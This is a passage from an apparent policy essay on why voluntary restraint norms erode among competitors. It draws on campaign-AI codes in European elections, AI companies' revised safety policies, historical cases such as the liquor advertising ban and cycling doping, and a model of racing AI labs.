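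Exploratory results like these are better for suggesting a hypothesis than for confirming one, because researchers who examine enough patterns will find some by chance. The copying is unlikely to be due to chance (p of 0.002 or less in the fullest analyses), but its cause is less certain. Suppose Ann opens with an unsafe step, Ben copies her, and Ann plays unsafe again because she had always meant to. The data would show Ann playing unsafe after Ben did, although Ben had not influenced her. Allowing for each player's first move reduces this problem but does not remove it, and Fernández Domingos and Han describe their results as associations. They could settle the question by having a computer choose the opponent's moves at random.

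The experiment also had no customers or voters who could punish a player for an unsafe step, and no player could win business by being known as the safe company. It therefore tests whether people take a risk when a rival does, but not whether they would still do so with a reputation to protect.

### Competition and moral behaviour

Competition might also weaken restraint by making it harder to afford. The economist Andrei Shleifer's *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004) discusses examples including child labour, corruption and the manipulation of company earnings. When unethical conduct cuts costs, competitors who engage in it can lower their prices. All the competitors' incomes then fall, including that of an owner who would have been willing to pay for better conduct. A publisher loyal to its illustrators might keep them while profits are good and drop them when cheaper books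 shrink its margins, even if its view of AI has not changed. Shleifer thought competition might still improve conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer and richer people are willing to pay more for ethics.

Other economists doubt that competition has this effect on most firms. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) use a theoretical model to show that intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who judge their actions by the consequences, but may lower the standards of non-profits and unusually ethical suppliers. If that is right, a non-profit newsroom like the Texas Tribune might find it harder to keep its policy under competitive pressure than a commercial paper with ordinary standards would.

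Experiments have disagreed about whether competition makes people behave worse, partly because researchers test it in different ways. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to design their own experiments and then ran 45 of the designs, with about 18,000 participants. Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, with a *d* of about 0.09. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who faced competition has about a 52% chance of behaving worse than a randomly chosen person who didn't.

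The results also varied far more between experimental designs than chance would explain, so no single experiment is a reliable guide to competition in general or to the AI race in particular. Competition may have a large effect in some fields and none in others, and the average effect is too small to support a general rule that competitors make one another behave worse.

### Party codes on campaign AI

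Several groups of political parties have written down the rules they expect one another to follow, which makes it easier to see which parties broke a rule and which never accepted it.

Five Swiss parties signed a joint declaration on AI before the federal election of October 2023. In GRÜNE's *KI-Kodex* (2023), the copy that the Swiss Greens published, the parties agreed to disclose any use of AI in audio or visual campaign material and not to use such material in negative campaigns. The declaration covered only the national parties, which promised to tell their candidates and local branches about it.

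The Radical-Liberals declined to sign. That July they had become the first Swiss party to use an AI-generated picture on a poster, according to The Swiss Times' *Federal elections 2023* (2023). Swissinfo's *Swiss political parties agree to limit use of AI ahead of elections* reports that they called it "absurd" to ban AI from negative campaigns when Photoshop could produce the same effects. In their own pledge, *Einsatz der Künstlichen Intelligenz in der politischen Kommunikation* (FDP.Die Liberalen, 2023), they promised to declare AI material and not to use it to deceive the public by attributing false facts or statements to people in other parties. The pledge left them free to attack opponents with AI if they did so honestly.

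The right-wing Swiss People's Party refused to make any commitment. Its general secretary, Peter Keller, argued that nobody could say exactly what counts as a negative campaign, and that anyone who uses AI crudely gets caught and suffers for it. Franz Grüter, a member of parliament for the party, told Swissinfo that a code between parties would not stop private individuals or other political groups.

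An incident six days before the election tested Keller's theory. Andreas Glarner of the People's Party posted a deepfake of Sibel Arslan, a Green member of parliament whose party had signed the code. In the video, she appeared to call for the expulsion of Turkish criminals and tell people to vote for the People's Party, according to World Radio Switzerland. Glarner had to remove the video and later pay almost 4,000 Swiss francs (about $4,700), according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliamentarian has to pay damages for fake video*. He paid because of legal action, and the sum was small for a national campaign.

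The code for the European Parliament elections of June 2024 was broader. Ten European parties, which are alliances of national parties, signed International IDEA's *Code of Conduct for the 2024 European Parliament Elections* (2024) and agreed to clearly label any AI-generated content they used. The code was voluntary and set no penalties.

Reports conflicted on whether Identity and Democracy (ID), a far-right alliance, would sign. Euronews (2024) reported on the day of the signing that ID had not signed but wanted to join, while the Italian news agency ANSA (2024) reported that it would not adhere. ID is on the final list, so it probably joined late. It then ignored the labelling rule. DFRLab's *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* (2024) found dozens of cases in which ID had used AI images, going back to autumn 2023, and only one with a label.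 ID had used unlabelled images before it signed, so it had shown no restraint for competitors to wear down.

National parties were bound only if they signed separately. The list shows seven that did, from Finland, Sweden, Denmark, Germany and Ireland, although DW, the German broadcaster, reported that all the French parties had agreed to label their images. Alliance4Europe's *Salvini and Lega's electoral campaign uses non-watermarked AI images* counted 19 posts with such images by Lega, an Italian member of ID, but noted that Lega had not signed.

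Evidence from France suggests that a successful rival's example is not enough to make other parties use AI-generated images. In *Artificial Elections*, Romano, Schueler and colleagues (2024) searched the official accounts of 38 French parties and coalitions for such images in May and June 2024. They found 51 posts, none labelled, and 49 came from three parties on the right and far right: Reconquête, Les Patriotes and Rassemblement National. Rassemblement National came first in the European election with 31.5% of the French vote. Other parties could have copied it in the parliamentary campaign that followed within weeks, but 33 of the 38 showed no AI images.

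AI Forensics, the research group behind the French study, repeated it for the municipal elections of March 2026. *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) reports that parties increasingly used AI-generated campaign material in place of material made by people, and that most of it was still unlabelled. The heaviest users included President Macron's party, Renaissance, though the earlier study had found no AI-generated material in its accounts. In 2024 Macron had been a favourite target of Rassemblement National's AI images.

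Of these cases, this one comes closest to a cautious party following its rivals. But image generators had improved greatly in two years, and Renaissance might have started using them even if no rival had. The two studies also covered different elections and different parties. Renaissance's records might show why it changed. If they don't, researchers could compare it with similar parties in countries where the far right made little use of AI.

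### A German agreement and a rival outside it

Six German parties made a similar promise two months before the federal election of February 2025. In the SPD's *Vereinbarung zu einem fairen Bundestagswahlkampf* (2024), they agreed to label AI-generated images, video and audio unmistakably with the words "KI-generierter Inhalt" (AI-generated content), and not to use deepfakes to make opponents appear to say things they had not said. A party that suspected a breach was to raise it with the other party's managers. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) was not involved, and the left-wing populist BSW refused to sign, according to The Swiss Times' *Parties agree on fairness agreement for Bundestag elections* (2024).

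*A new face of political advertising?* (Geise, Luther and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,868 images that the parties and their youth organisations posted on Instagram in the last six weeks of the campaign. It classified 68 as AI-generated, none of which carried a label. Of these, 39 came from the AfD, eight from the Christian Social Union (CSU), which had signed the agreement, and only three from BSW, which had refused. Another 13 came from the youth wing of the Social Democrats, who had also signed, though it is unclear from the text whether the agreement covered youth organisations.

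So at least one party broke a promise it had made weeks earlier, and refusing to sign did not predict heavier AI use. But there is little sign that the AfD's example spread. AI images made up about half of what the AfD posted throughout the six weeks, while the share across all parties stayed small. If rivals had been responding with AI images of their own, that share should have grown as election day approached.

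These counts depend on the judgement of human coders, who looked for signs such as faulty textures and extra fingers. Geise and colleagues relied on them because two commercial detectors disagreed badly with each other and with the coders. A cautious party that used AI skilfully might have escaped notice. Six weeks is also little time to change a campaign's style.

The six parties may not have counted the AfD among the competitors whose conduct mattered to them. In the same agreement, they ruled out any cooperation with it. The AfD competed with them for votes but was probably not part of what Bicchieri calls their reference network, so its behaviour gave them no reason to think the norm among themselves had collapsed. A similar number of AI images from a fellow signatory might have damaged that norm more.

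### Competitors in AI companies' safety policies

Some AI companies now state, in rules they have written for themselves, what they would do if a rival behaved less carefully. These rules address catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, rather than reputational ones. They are still relevant because the companies have publicly explained how a competitor's conduct affects their own.

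In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed. It would then have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

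OpenAI treats this as a question of marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what already exists. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model, withholding the same help protects few people. This substitution argument also applied to military suppliers, and it has the same weakness here. A second model may reach many more users or be easier to misuse, and the company estimating that difference wants to release the model. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

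The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) objects to the framework as a whole.

OpenAI's policy is in effect a form of conditional compliance, but with a higher threshold than in the assurance game, where suspicion alone can end restraint. OpenAI promised not to loosen its safeguards until a rival's release is confirmed, so a rumour about a rival's plans would not be enough if it keeps to that condition. The clause could discourage a rival from cutting corners if that rival would prefer OpenAI to stay careful, but it could also reassure a rival's managers that they would not be alone for long if they did.

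Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version. The best-known promise in the original was to pause development if the company could not make it safe enough, whatever other companies did. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic dropped the promise and argued in the new policy that if careful companies paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would "lose their ability to do safety research". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

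Anthropic (2026) presented the change as keeping what had worked and becoming more transparent. It now publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports. The policy also separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which amount to proposing a limit that binds all competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps that structure and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

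Anthropic's argument is plausible for a company whose rivals would carry on without it. But every leading developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will pause, even if they would all prefer a joint pause. The argument also depends on one company's pause having no influence on anyone else, but a pause by a leading company might alarm governments into acting or give cautious staff at other companies an example to point to.

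A company that relaxes a costly rule can also conveniently blame its competitors, as Raw Story did. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. If other companies' staff and critics now expect such promises to fail, the next company to make one will gain less goodwill and do less to reassure its rivals.

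Anthropic published the new policy on 24 February, the same day that Hegseth gave Amodei a deadline over military use. Two days later the company refused to give way. In the same week, it had given up one unilateral limit and risked billions of dollars to keep another. OpenAI and other willing rivals could replace it in both cases, so their presence alone can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the military contract brought in only a small part of Anthropic's revenue, whereas a pause would have stopped it from developing the models on which all its revenue depends.

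### Copying, narrowing and advertising

An organisation copies a rival when the rival's adoption leads it to do something it used to avoid. Google's release of Bard within months of ChatGPT is the clearest example, and Renaissance may be another. A claim of copying requires evidence that the organisation changed after its rival did, and that similar organisations without such a rival changed less.

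An organisation can also keep its rule but narrow it, so that more conduct is allowed under the same name. Raw Story still has an AI policy, which now allows AI to write background paragraphs. Anthropic likewise still has a Responsible Scaling Policy. Google went further in 2025 and deleted its pledge on weapons.

The narrowing of a rule is hard to detect by counting violations. Suppose a Swiss party posts ten AI-generated cartoons that mock an opponent, labels them all and deceives nobody. The posts would break the five-party code ten times but comply with the Radical-Liberals' pledge. If the five parties switched to the narrower rule, their recorded compliance could improve while they used more AI against one another. Researchers therefore need to record what an organisation does as well as whether it keeps its current rules.

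Some abstainers respond to a rival's adoption of AI by advertising their restraint. Talarico's line about being made by humans would have meant little if Republicans had not been using AI heavily while most Democratic advertisements avoided it. A rival's adoption can make abstaining worth advertising, because customers who dislike AI have no reason to seek out an abstainer when everyone abstains.

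Advertising restraint also makes it easier to keep. A party that has printed its promise on every video would look hypocritical for breaking it, so it faces a larger penalty for using AI than before. But the promise may cover less than voters suppose, as Talarico's line did.

### Falling compliance and falling disapproval

The counts of posts and advertisements measure compliance. If more parties use unlabelled AI images each year and keep using them, that is one kind of norm erosion, but it does not show that anyone has come to think the practice acceptable. People often condemn a practice even when they and their competitors engage in it. As long as they still condemn it, a scandal or a new agreement might restore compliance fairly quickly, but little of the norm is left to restore once they stop.

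The American midterms show that compliance with a norm can fall even when most people disapprove of breaking it. Campaigns spent far more on AI advertisements than in 2024, yet 95% of likely voters still rejected the kind of fake video that some of those advertisements contained. To find out whether disapproval is falling, researchers would have to ask the same question in the same words at several elections. If the share fell from 95% to 70% by 2028, the norm would be weakening, even if a new law led campaigns to make fewer such videos that year.

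Voters' answers are only half of the evidence, because a norm of restraint also depends on what competitors expect of one another. Researchers could ask campaign managers how many of their rivals use AI, whether they think less of those who do, and whether they expect others to think the same. If a manager's estimate of how many rivals use AI rises but the other two answers stay the same, the manager has lost confidence in others' compliance but still holds the norm.

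In the studies of software engineers, the penalty for using AI came mostly from people who did not use it themselves. Average disapproval in a field could therefore fall because new staff who already use AI replace older colleagues who don't, even if a rival's example persuaded no one. Following the same people over time would show whether they changed their minds, and comparing fields where a rival adopted early with fields where none did would help to show whether the rival was responsible.

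How people break a rule is also evidence of whether it still holds. A party that hides its use of AI still expects to be punished for it, so the absence of labels in the German campaign is some evidence that the disapproval had survived, although carelessness would also explain it. Open, unapologetic use is a worse sign for the norm. When Mike Collins defended his deepfake of Jon Ossoff by citing the White House, he was appealing to what others do, as people tend to when they think a rule has lapsed. Glarner, whose party had rejected the Swiss code, defended his video by pointing out that it carried a symbol showing that AI had made it, so even he seems to have thought that a label was expected.

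## Earlier restraint norms that collapsed or survived

Political parties and companies have had generative AI for only a few years, so nobody can yet tell whether their norms about it are eroding permanently, but the outcomes of some older norms are known. American distillers kept liquor off television for 48 years, then dropped the rule within eight months of the first breach. Presidential candidates gave up public financing almost as abruptly. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany soon abandoned their limits on submarines and bombing, but never used poison gas against each other in battle. Doping in professional cycling, by contrast, was close to universal in the 1990s and seems to have declined since testing improved.

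### The distillers' ban on broadcast advertising

American distillers voluntarily gave up radio advertising in 1936, three years after the end of Prohibition, and extended the ban to television in 1948. The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads* reports that, according to their trade association, DISCUS, the distillers were grateful to have their licences back, felt politically insecure and offered the ban as a conciliatory gesture. Brewers and winemakers, whom the public viewed more kindly, made no such promise.

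In 1995 Seagram, a large distiller, began planning to leave the industry's voluntary ban on television advertising. *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads* (Thomas Hemphill, Regulation, 1998) describes the company's 27-page internal memorandum. Marketing executives had evidence that television had helped makers of cameras and nicotine patches take customers from competitors. They decided to start quietly on cable and local stations instead of announcing the change.

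In March 1996 Seagram ran a whiskey commercial during a little-watched equestrian event on cable, and in June it ran the commercial again on a station in Corpus Christi, Texas. About 100 people called Seagram after the Texas broadcast, with mixed opinions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*. Two other distillers soon followed. On 7 November, a DISCUS board whose members sold about 90% of the country's spirits voted unanimously to end the ban.

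The unanimous vote suggests that many distillers had been waiting for someone else to go first. They had for years resented the brewers' freedom to advertise, and annual sales of spirits had fallen from about 200 million cases in 1979 to 135 million in 1996. But the ban can't be the main cause of that decline, because sales peaked 31 years after the ban reached television. Analysts also blamed healthier habits and stricter attitudes to drink-driving. Like Raw Story with its AI rules, the distillers may have overestimated how much their restraint was hurting them.

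Outsiders objected loudly but had little power over the distillers. President Clinton told them to "get back on the ban". The Supreme Court had just made it harder to restrict truthful advertising, so a law against the ads was unlikely to survive in court. The Federal Communications Commission split two to two on whether to investigate.

Broadcasters had more effect, because ABC, CBS, Fox and most major cable channels refused liquor commercials, and some radio groups that had carried them without complaint stopped. Hemphill attributes this to fear of losing beer revenue. Brewers had spent $626 million on television in 1995, and broadcasters worried that a public outcry would lead to limits on beer advertising too. Even so, the Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that Seagram's advertisements had reached 51 television markets and 119 radio markets by April 1998. The distillers had abandoned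 their own norm, but broadcasters' fear of a public outcry still kept liquor advertising off most national television.

The distillers also kept a narrower norm, a code on the content and placement of advertisements. A board reviews complaints and can urge advertisers to change or withdraw an advertisement. DISCUS's *Semi Annual Code Report July 2005 December 2005* claims that members had complied with every decision for decades. The association is judging its own members, and its claim covers only advertisements that drew complaints.

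### Public financing of presidential campaigns

After the Watergate scandal, Congress offered presidential nominees public money for the general election if they accepted a spending limit and gave up private donations. Nominees could refuse, but every major-party nominee from 1976 to 2004 took the money.

In February 2007 Barack Obama proposed a way to preserve the public financing system for presidential campaigns, which he called "in danger of collapse". He would raise private donations provisionally and return them if his opponent also agreed to use only public money, according to a New York Times report quoted by The American Presidency Project. John McCain joined the proposal. Obama later put his conditional commitment in writing, saying that as the nominee he would "aggressively pursue" such an agreement, according to PolitiFact's *He said he'd pursue it but opted out*.

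In June 2008 Obama became the first major nominee to refuse the public money. McCain said the same day that he would take it (Associated Press' *Obama forgoes public funding*). Obama's campaign argued that McCain and the Republican National Committee had in effect been running a general election campaign on private money since March. McCain had also withdrawn from public funding for the primaries (Gulf News' *Obama rejects public funding*), so each side could accuse the other of abandoning public funding first.

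Obama had stronger reasons to opt out of public financing than McCain's conduct. He raised $745.7 million for the primary and general elections, according to the FEC's *2008 presidential receipts nearly double 2004 totals* (2009), while McCain received $84.1 million in public money for the general election. The two totals cover different periods, but they show how little the grant was worth to a candidate with Obama's donors. His promise to abstain from private money if McCain did described an assurance game, but by June opting out was better for him whatever McCain chose.

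McCain lost, and Obama could easily outspend him, but an unpopular Republican president and a financial crisis also hurt him. McCain may not have given up much by taking the grant. In May 2008, his best fundraising month so far, he raised $21.5 million. At that rate he would have raised about $43 million in the two months before the election, roughly half the value of the grant. Donors might have given more as the vote approached, but taking the grant was at least a reasonable financial decision.

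The spending limit applied only to a candidate who took the grant, so it bound McCain but not Obama. After the FEC approved his grant in September (*Commission approves public funds for McCain-Palin*, 2008), McCain could no longer respond to Obama by raising private money for his own campaign, except to cover legal and accounting costs.

Neither nominee took the grant in 2012, and no major-party nominee has taken it since. Obama was the first to refuse the limit openly, but candidates had been getting around it for years, which had already eroded the norm. Catholic Online reports that both parties had raised hundreds of millions of dollars for their national committees, including $131 million that President Clinton helped the Democrats raise for his 1996 re-election.

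### Submarines, bombing and gas in the Second World War

Before World War II, governments had condemned submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and the use of poison gas. Britain and Germany wanted to keep all three limits when the fighting began. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, Legro (1994) asks why accidents helped destroy the limits on submarine attacks and bombing but not the limit on gas.

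The submarine limit failed first. An international agreement barred submarines from sinking merchant or passenger ships without providing for the safety of the people on board, and Hitler had ordered his captains to obey it. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the British liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. The captain said he had mistaken it for a warship. Britain called the attack deliberate and took defensive measures, some of which broke the spirit of the agreement. German submariners then used those measures to argue for unrestricted attacks, and by October Germany was largely carrying out such attacks against British ships. Britain did the same in the spring of 1940.

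The limit on bombing lasted longer. British aircraft bombed Mönchengladbach on the night of 11 May 1940, possibly by accident, and Britain approved a bombing campaign four days later. Historians dispute whether Germany had already broken the limit at Warsaw and Rotterdam. Germany did not retaliate for the British raids. On 24 August, twelve German bombers missed their targets and hit London, killing four people. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and Britain sent about 100 bombers to Berlin.

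Accidents with gas did not lead to such a spiral. When Polish defenders used mustard gas at the Jasło bridge in 1939 and killed several Germans, the German military assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it. In December 1943 a German bomb hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. The raid and the gas killed some 1,000 people. The Allies censored reports of the gas and did not use the disaster as an excuse to retaliate.

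Legro argues that each armed service had its own beliefs about the right way to fight and responded to accidents in line with those beliefs. German submariners had trained to attack trade, whereas the British navy prized battleships and thought little of submarines. In December 1939 a British submarine captain had an easy shot at the German liner *Bremen*, but he surfaced and ordered the ship to stop, as the rules required. The British air force believed in breaking an enemy's morale by bombing its cities, while the German air force mainly supported the army. Neither country's army liked gas, because it complicated the battlefield and brought in civilian chemists.

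Fear of retaliation is the more familiar explanation for why gas was not used. It also fits the submarine war. Britain could do little in return with its submarines, because Germany depended less on sea trade than Britain did and the British surface fleet soon cleared much of Germany's shipping from the seas. The bombing war is harder to explain this way, because both countries could bomb each other's cities and eventually did. Germany's failure to respond in May 1940 fits Legro's account better, though Hitler also hoped to make peace with Britain.

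It is difficult to separate fear from dislike as reasons for restraint in using gas. British commanders ignored strong evidence that Japan was using gas in China because they feared gas attacks on India. They still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was no longer at risk, which suggests that they had other reasons. Germany's preference for fast attacks does not explain its own restraint very well by 1944, because gas generally helped the side trying to slow an enemy's advance, and that side was now Germany. Fear of retaliation explains it better. Churchill had promised Stalin in 1942 that Britain would retaliate if Germany used gas on the Soviet Union. Price and Tannenwald conclude in *Norms and Deterrence* that deterrence alone does not account for the non-use of chemical weapons, and that norms must be part of the explanation.

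Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, judges that twentieth-century states generally followed the chemical weapons treaties but generally failed to respect limits on targeting civilians.

### Doping in professional cycling

Cyclists had doped for about a century before the late 1980s, when some began using erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells. In *Report to the President of the Union Cycliste Internationale*, Marty, Nicholson and Haas (2015) put the performance gain from EPO at 10% to 15%. They led an independent commission for the sport's governing body, the UCI, and their team spoke to 174 people.

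The UCI banned EPO in 1991 but had no test for it, and the first positive results came only in 2001. A 1994 report estimated that 60% to 80% of professional riders in Italy were using EPO, and some riders told the commission that the figure across the sport was above 90%. Marty and colleagues conclude that a rider who wanted to be competitive in the big races had no real choice but to use it. Of these older norms, this is the clearest case of caution giving way to competition. EPO gave riders a large advantage, users were very unlikely to be caught, and those who abstained finished behind.

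In 1997 the UCI, cycling's governing body, introduced a health rule that made doping worse. It barred men from racing if red cells made up more than 50% of their blood. Many riders had natural levels in the low or mid-40s, so they took EPO until they were just under the limit, and some carried centrifuges to check. One former rider said his colleagues saw the rule as permission to dope up to 50%.

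Marty and colleagues found that the UCI had tried to contain doping because catching many cheats would have damaged the sport's image. It announced tests in advance and left riders unattended, which gave them time to hide the evidence. It also accepted a backdated prescription from the sport's greatest star, Lance Armstrong.

The UCI became stricter about doping from about 2006. It tested more riders outside competitions, and in 2008 it introduced the biological passport, which tracks each rider's blood over several years so that testers can notice a drug's effects without detecting the drug itself. Reticulocytes are young red blood cells whose numbers rise during EPO use and fall afterwards. Cyclingnews' *The anti-doping frontier* reports that about 10% of samples from 2001 to 2007 had extreme reticulocyte values, compared with 2% to 3% after the passport's introduction.

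The German Sport University Cologne's *UCI Blood Study (2005)* found that low reticulocyte counts had been growing more common since 2003, so the later drop in their frequency did not just continue an earlier improvement. But riders who know what testers measure can adjust their doping to keep those measurements normal. Many seem to have switched to very small doses of EPO, which are harder to detect. Doping in small amounts still helps. In one Danish study, small blood infusions improved time-trial performance by 5%.

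Race times are a rough check on doping that doesn't depend on blood samples. In 2022 the leading riders climbed Alpe d'Huez more than three minutes slower than Marco Pantani had in 1995, despite having lighter bicycles. Tactics and weather affect any single climb, but this fits the commission's view that doping now brings smaller gains, even if it has not become rarer. The commission also thought that riders now had a real choice about whether to dope.

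Independent testing can't have caused cycling's first improvement, because it came later. UCI leaders were still interfering with the testers' work after 2008, and a separate body, the International Testing Agency, took over only in 2021. Better tests and a governing body that wanted to catch dopers came first. "Repair" may also overstate what happened, since cycling had long banned doping but perhaps never had a norm against it that most riders accepted.

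### Why some norms lasted

| Norm | Visibility of breaches | First breaker's gain | Possible retaliation | Outside enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquor advertising ban | High | Sales from other brands | Advertise too | Some broadcasters, later | Ended in eight months |
| Public financing | High | Very large | Refuse the grant too | Only against those who took it | Ended by the next election |
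| Submarine limits | High, motive unclear | Large for Germany | Weak | None | Failed within weeks |
| Bombing limits | High, motive unclear | Uncertain | Strong | None | Failed within a year |
| Gas | Partly hidden | Uncertain | Strong | None | Held between Britain and Germany |
| Doping ban, 1990s | Very low | 10% to 15% | Dope too | Weak | Widely broken |
| Doping ban, after 2008 | Higher | Smaller | Dope too | Tests and suspensions | Partly recovered |

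Visibility helps a norm only if someone punishes the breaches that come to light. Everyone could see Seagram's commercials, and other distillers learned from the weak reaction that they could safely follow. Testing made doping easier to detect and led to suspensions. Secrecy may even have protected the norm against using gas. If the Allies had publicised Bari as an enemy atrocity, they would have found it harder not to respond. This fits Bicchieri's hypothesis that norms can survive breaches that few people know about.

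A threat to retaliate in kind protects a norm only until someone breaks it, because carrying out the threat means breaking the norm too, as Britain did when it bombed Berlin. The threat also doesn't deter anyone who would welcome the retaliation. Distillers who wanted to advertise, for example, had no reason to mind if others did the same. Cycling's drug testers, by contrast, could punish a rider without breaking the norm themselves.

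Outside enforcement made the difference in cycling, the only case here where the same competitors can be compared under weak and strong enforcement. Restraint on gas didn't depend on it. No court or inspector enforced the norm in wartime, but armed forces didn't much want to use gas. Many distillers disliked their ban but kept it for decades, until one modest breach ended it. Counting compliance in 1995 would not have distinguished the distillers who believed in the ban from those who were tired of it.

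These few cases can't show which condition matters most. With seven results in the table and at least five possible explanations, including military culture, several combinations would fit equally well. The wartime cases also involve the same two governments, and what each did at sea probably affected what it expected in the air. Reputation was only one motive among several, especially in war. Famous breaches also leave more records than rules that everyone keeps, so a list of well-known norms will make restraint look more fragile than it is. A fairer test would take every voluntary ban that trade associations adopted in some period and count how many survived their first breach.

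## What keeps restraint stable among competitors

In an economic model from November 2026, when one of three competing AI companies almost stops its research, safety improves only about a quarter as much as it would if all three were bound by the same limit. A shared limit needs someone to detect and punish breaches, and American antitrust law may stop companies from agreeing to one among themselves. Most existing rules on AI only require disclosure, and their penalties are small or seldom applied.

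What keeps restraint stable depends on which game the competitors are in. In the two-competitor model's assurance game, trust in the other side is enough. In its prisoner's dilemma, with a 20% chance of discovery, a competitor that adopts alone is still better off by 1 than if it had abstained. An expected fine of more than 1 would turn the dilemma into an assurance game, and one of more than 2 would make abstaining the better choice even against a rival that had adopted. If the regulator catches only one adopter in five, the actual fine must be more than 5 for the first effect and more than 10 for the second.

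### One lab's restraint and a common limit

If everyone complies with a common limit, no one gains by adopting alone or loses by abstaining alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much this matters in a race between AI labs, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. More of this research helps the lab finish sooner but increases the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab's value.

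The model uses these quantities:

- *N* is the number of labs.
- *B* is the enterprise value, which each lab has at the end if there is no catastrophe, whether or not it wins the race.
- Π is the prize, the extra value that goes to the lab that wins commercial leadership.
- *p* is a lab's probability of winning the prize.
- κ is the contest sensitivity. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by *e*^κ.
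- *r* is the monthly discount rate, the cost of waiting.

In Gan's baseline, *N* is 3, Π is three times *B*, κ is 0.075 and *r* is 0.25%. With these values, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds by about 2.5.

Suppose one lab slows down. The other labs' waiting costs and the danger of their own research stay the same, so their response depends on the prize. Each now has a better chance, *p*, of winning. An extra month's lead adds κ*p*(1 − *p*) to that chance, an amount that grows as *p* rises towards one half. But the lab's expected payoff, *B* + Π*p*, has grown too, so the same increase in *p* raises the payoff by a smaller proportion. The gain from one more month, as a share of the payoff, is κΠ*p*(1 − *p*) / (*B* + Π*p*).

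When one lab shows a little restraint, its rivals slow down if the prize is large, because the second effect then outweighs the first, and speed up if it is small. Near a symmetric starting point, the threshold is Π/*B* = *N*(*N* − 2), where Π is the prize, *B* is the enterprise value and *N* is the number of labs. With three labs, the prize must be more than three times the enterprise value for the rivals to slow down, and with four labs, more than eight times. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down.

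The table shows the three-lab case with κ at 0.075. One lab falls about nine months behind, so its chance of winning drops from a third to 20% and each rival's rises to 40%.

| Prize (Π) | Gain from a month's lead, all level | Gain after one lab slows | Rivals' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × *B* | 1.25% | 1.29% | Speed up |
| 3 × *B* | 2.50% | 2.45% | Slow slightly |
| 12 × *B* | 4.00% | 3.72% | Slow |

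The middle row is Gan's baseline, which lies exactly on the dividing line. Rivals there ignore a very small restraint but slow down in response to a large one. If one lab cuts research from 50% of its computing power to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three cut to 0.06%, the common level that maximizes their joint payoff, the probability would fall to 6%.

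A voluntary promise to keep to that pace would not hold. A lab that secretly arrived a month earlier would lose about 0.08% of its expected payoff through added danger, because it bears only a third of the harm to the industry. It would gain 0.25% by waiting less and 2.5% through better odds of winning. The total gain is about 33 times the loss, so the labs face something like a prisoner's dilemma even if they trust one another completely.

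The probabilities are scenario assumptions. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. In the model, each lab also picks one research share for the whole race, so none can punish a cheat by speeding up later. Real labs could, so a pledge might be more stable than the model implies if they noticed the cheating in time. Gan reports that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), examines detection, response times and monitoring costs in agreements between countries, also with illustrative numbers.

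Fear of catastrophe drives Gan's labs, and reputation plays no part. The argument also applies to reputation when one firm's misconduct harms its whole industry. For example, a newspaper that hides its use of AI may make readers suspicious of every newspaper, but it keeps all the savings.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. President Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies promised internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties or limit on speed.

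In the model, the accord therefore does not slow the race. Audits might persuade labs to do more safety work, but the added safety would let them race harder. If every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, capability research would rise from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 54%, or to 4% if the labs also had a common limit.

Gan finds one way to slow the labs without imposing limits on them. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would choose to slow to the pace they would agree on if they coordinated. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they release.

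### Promises with a penalty attached

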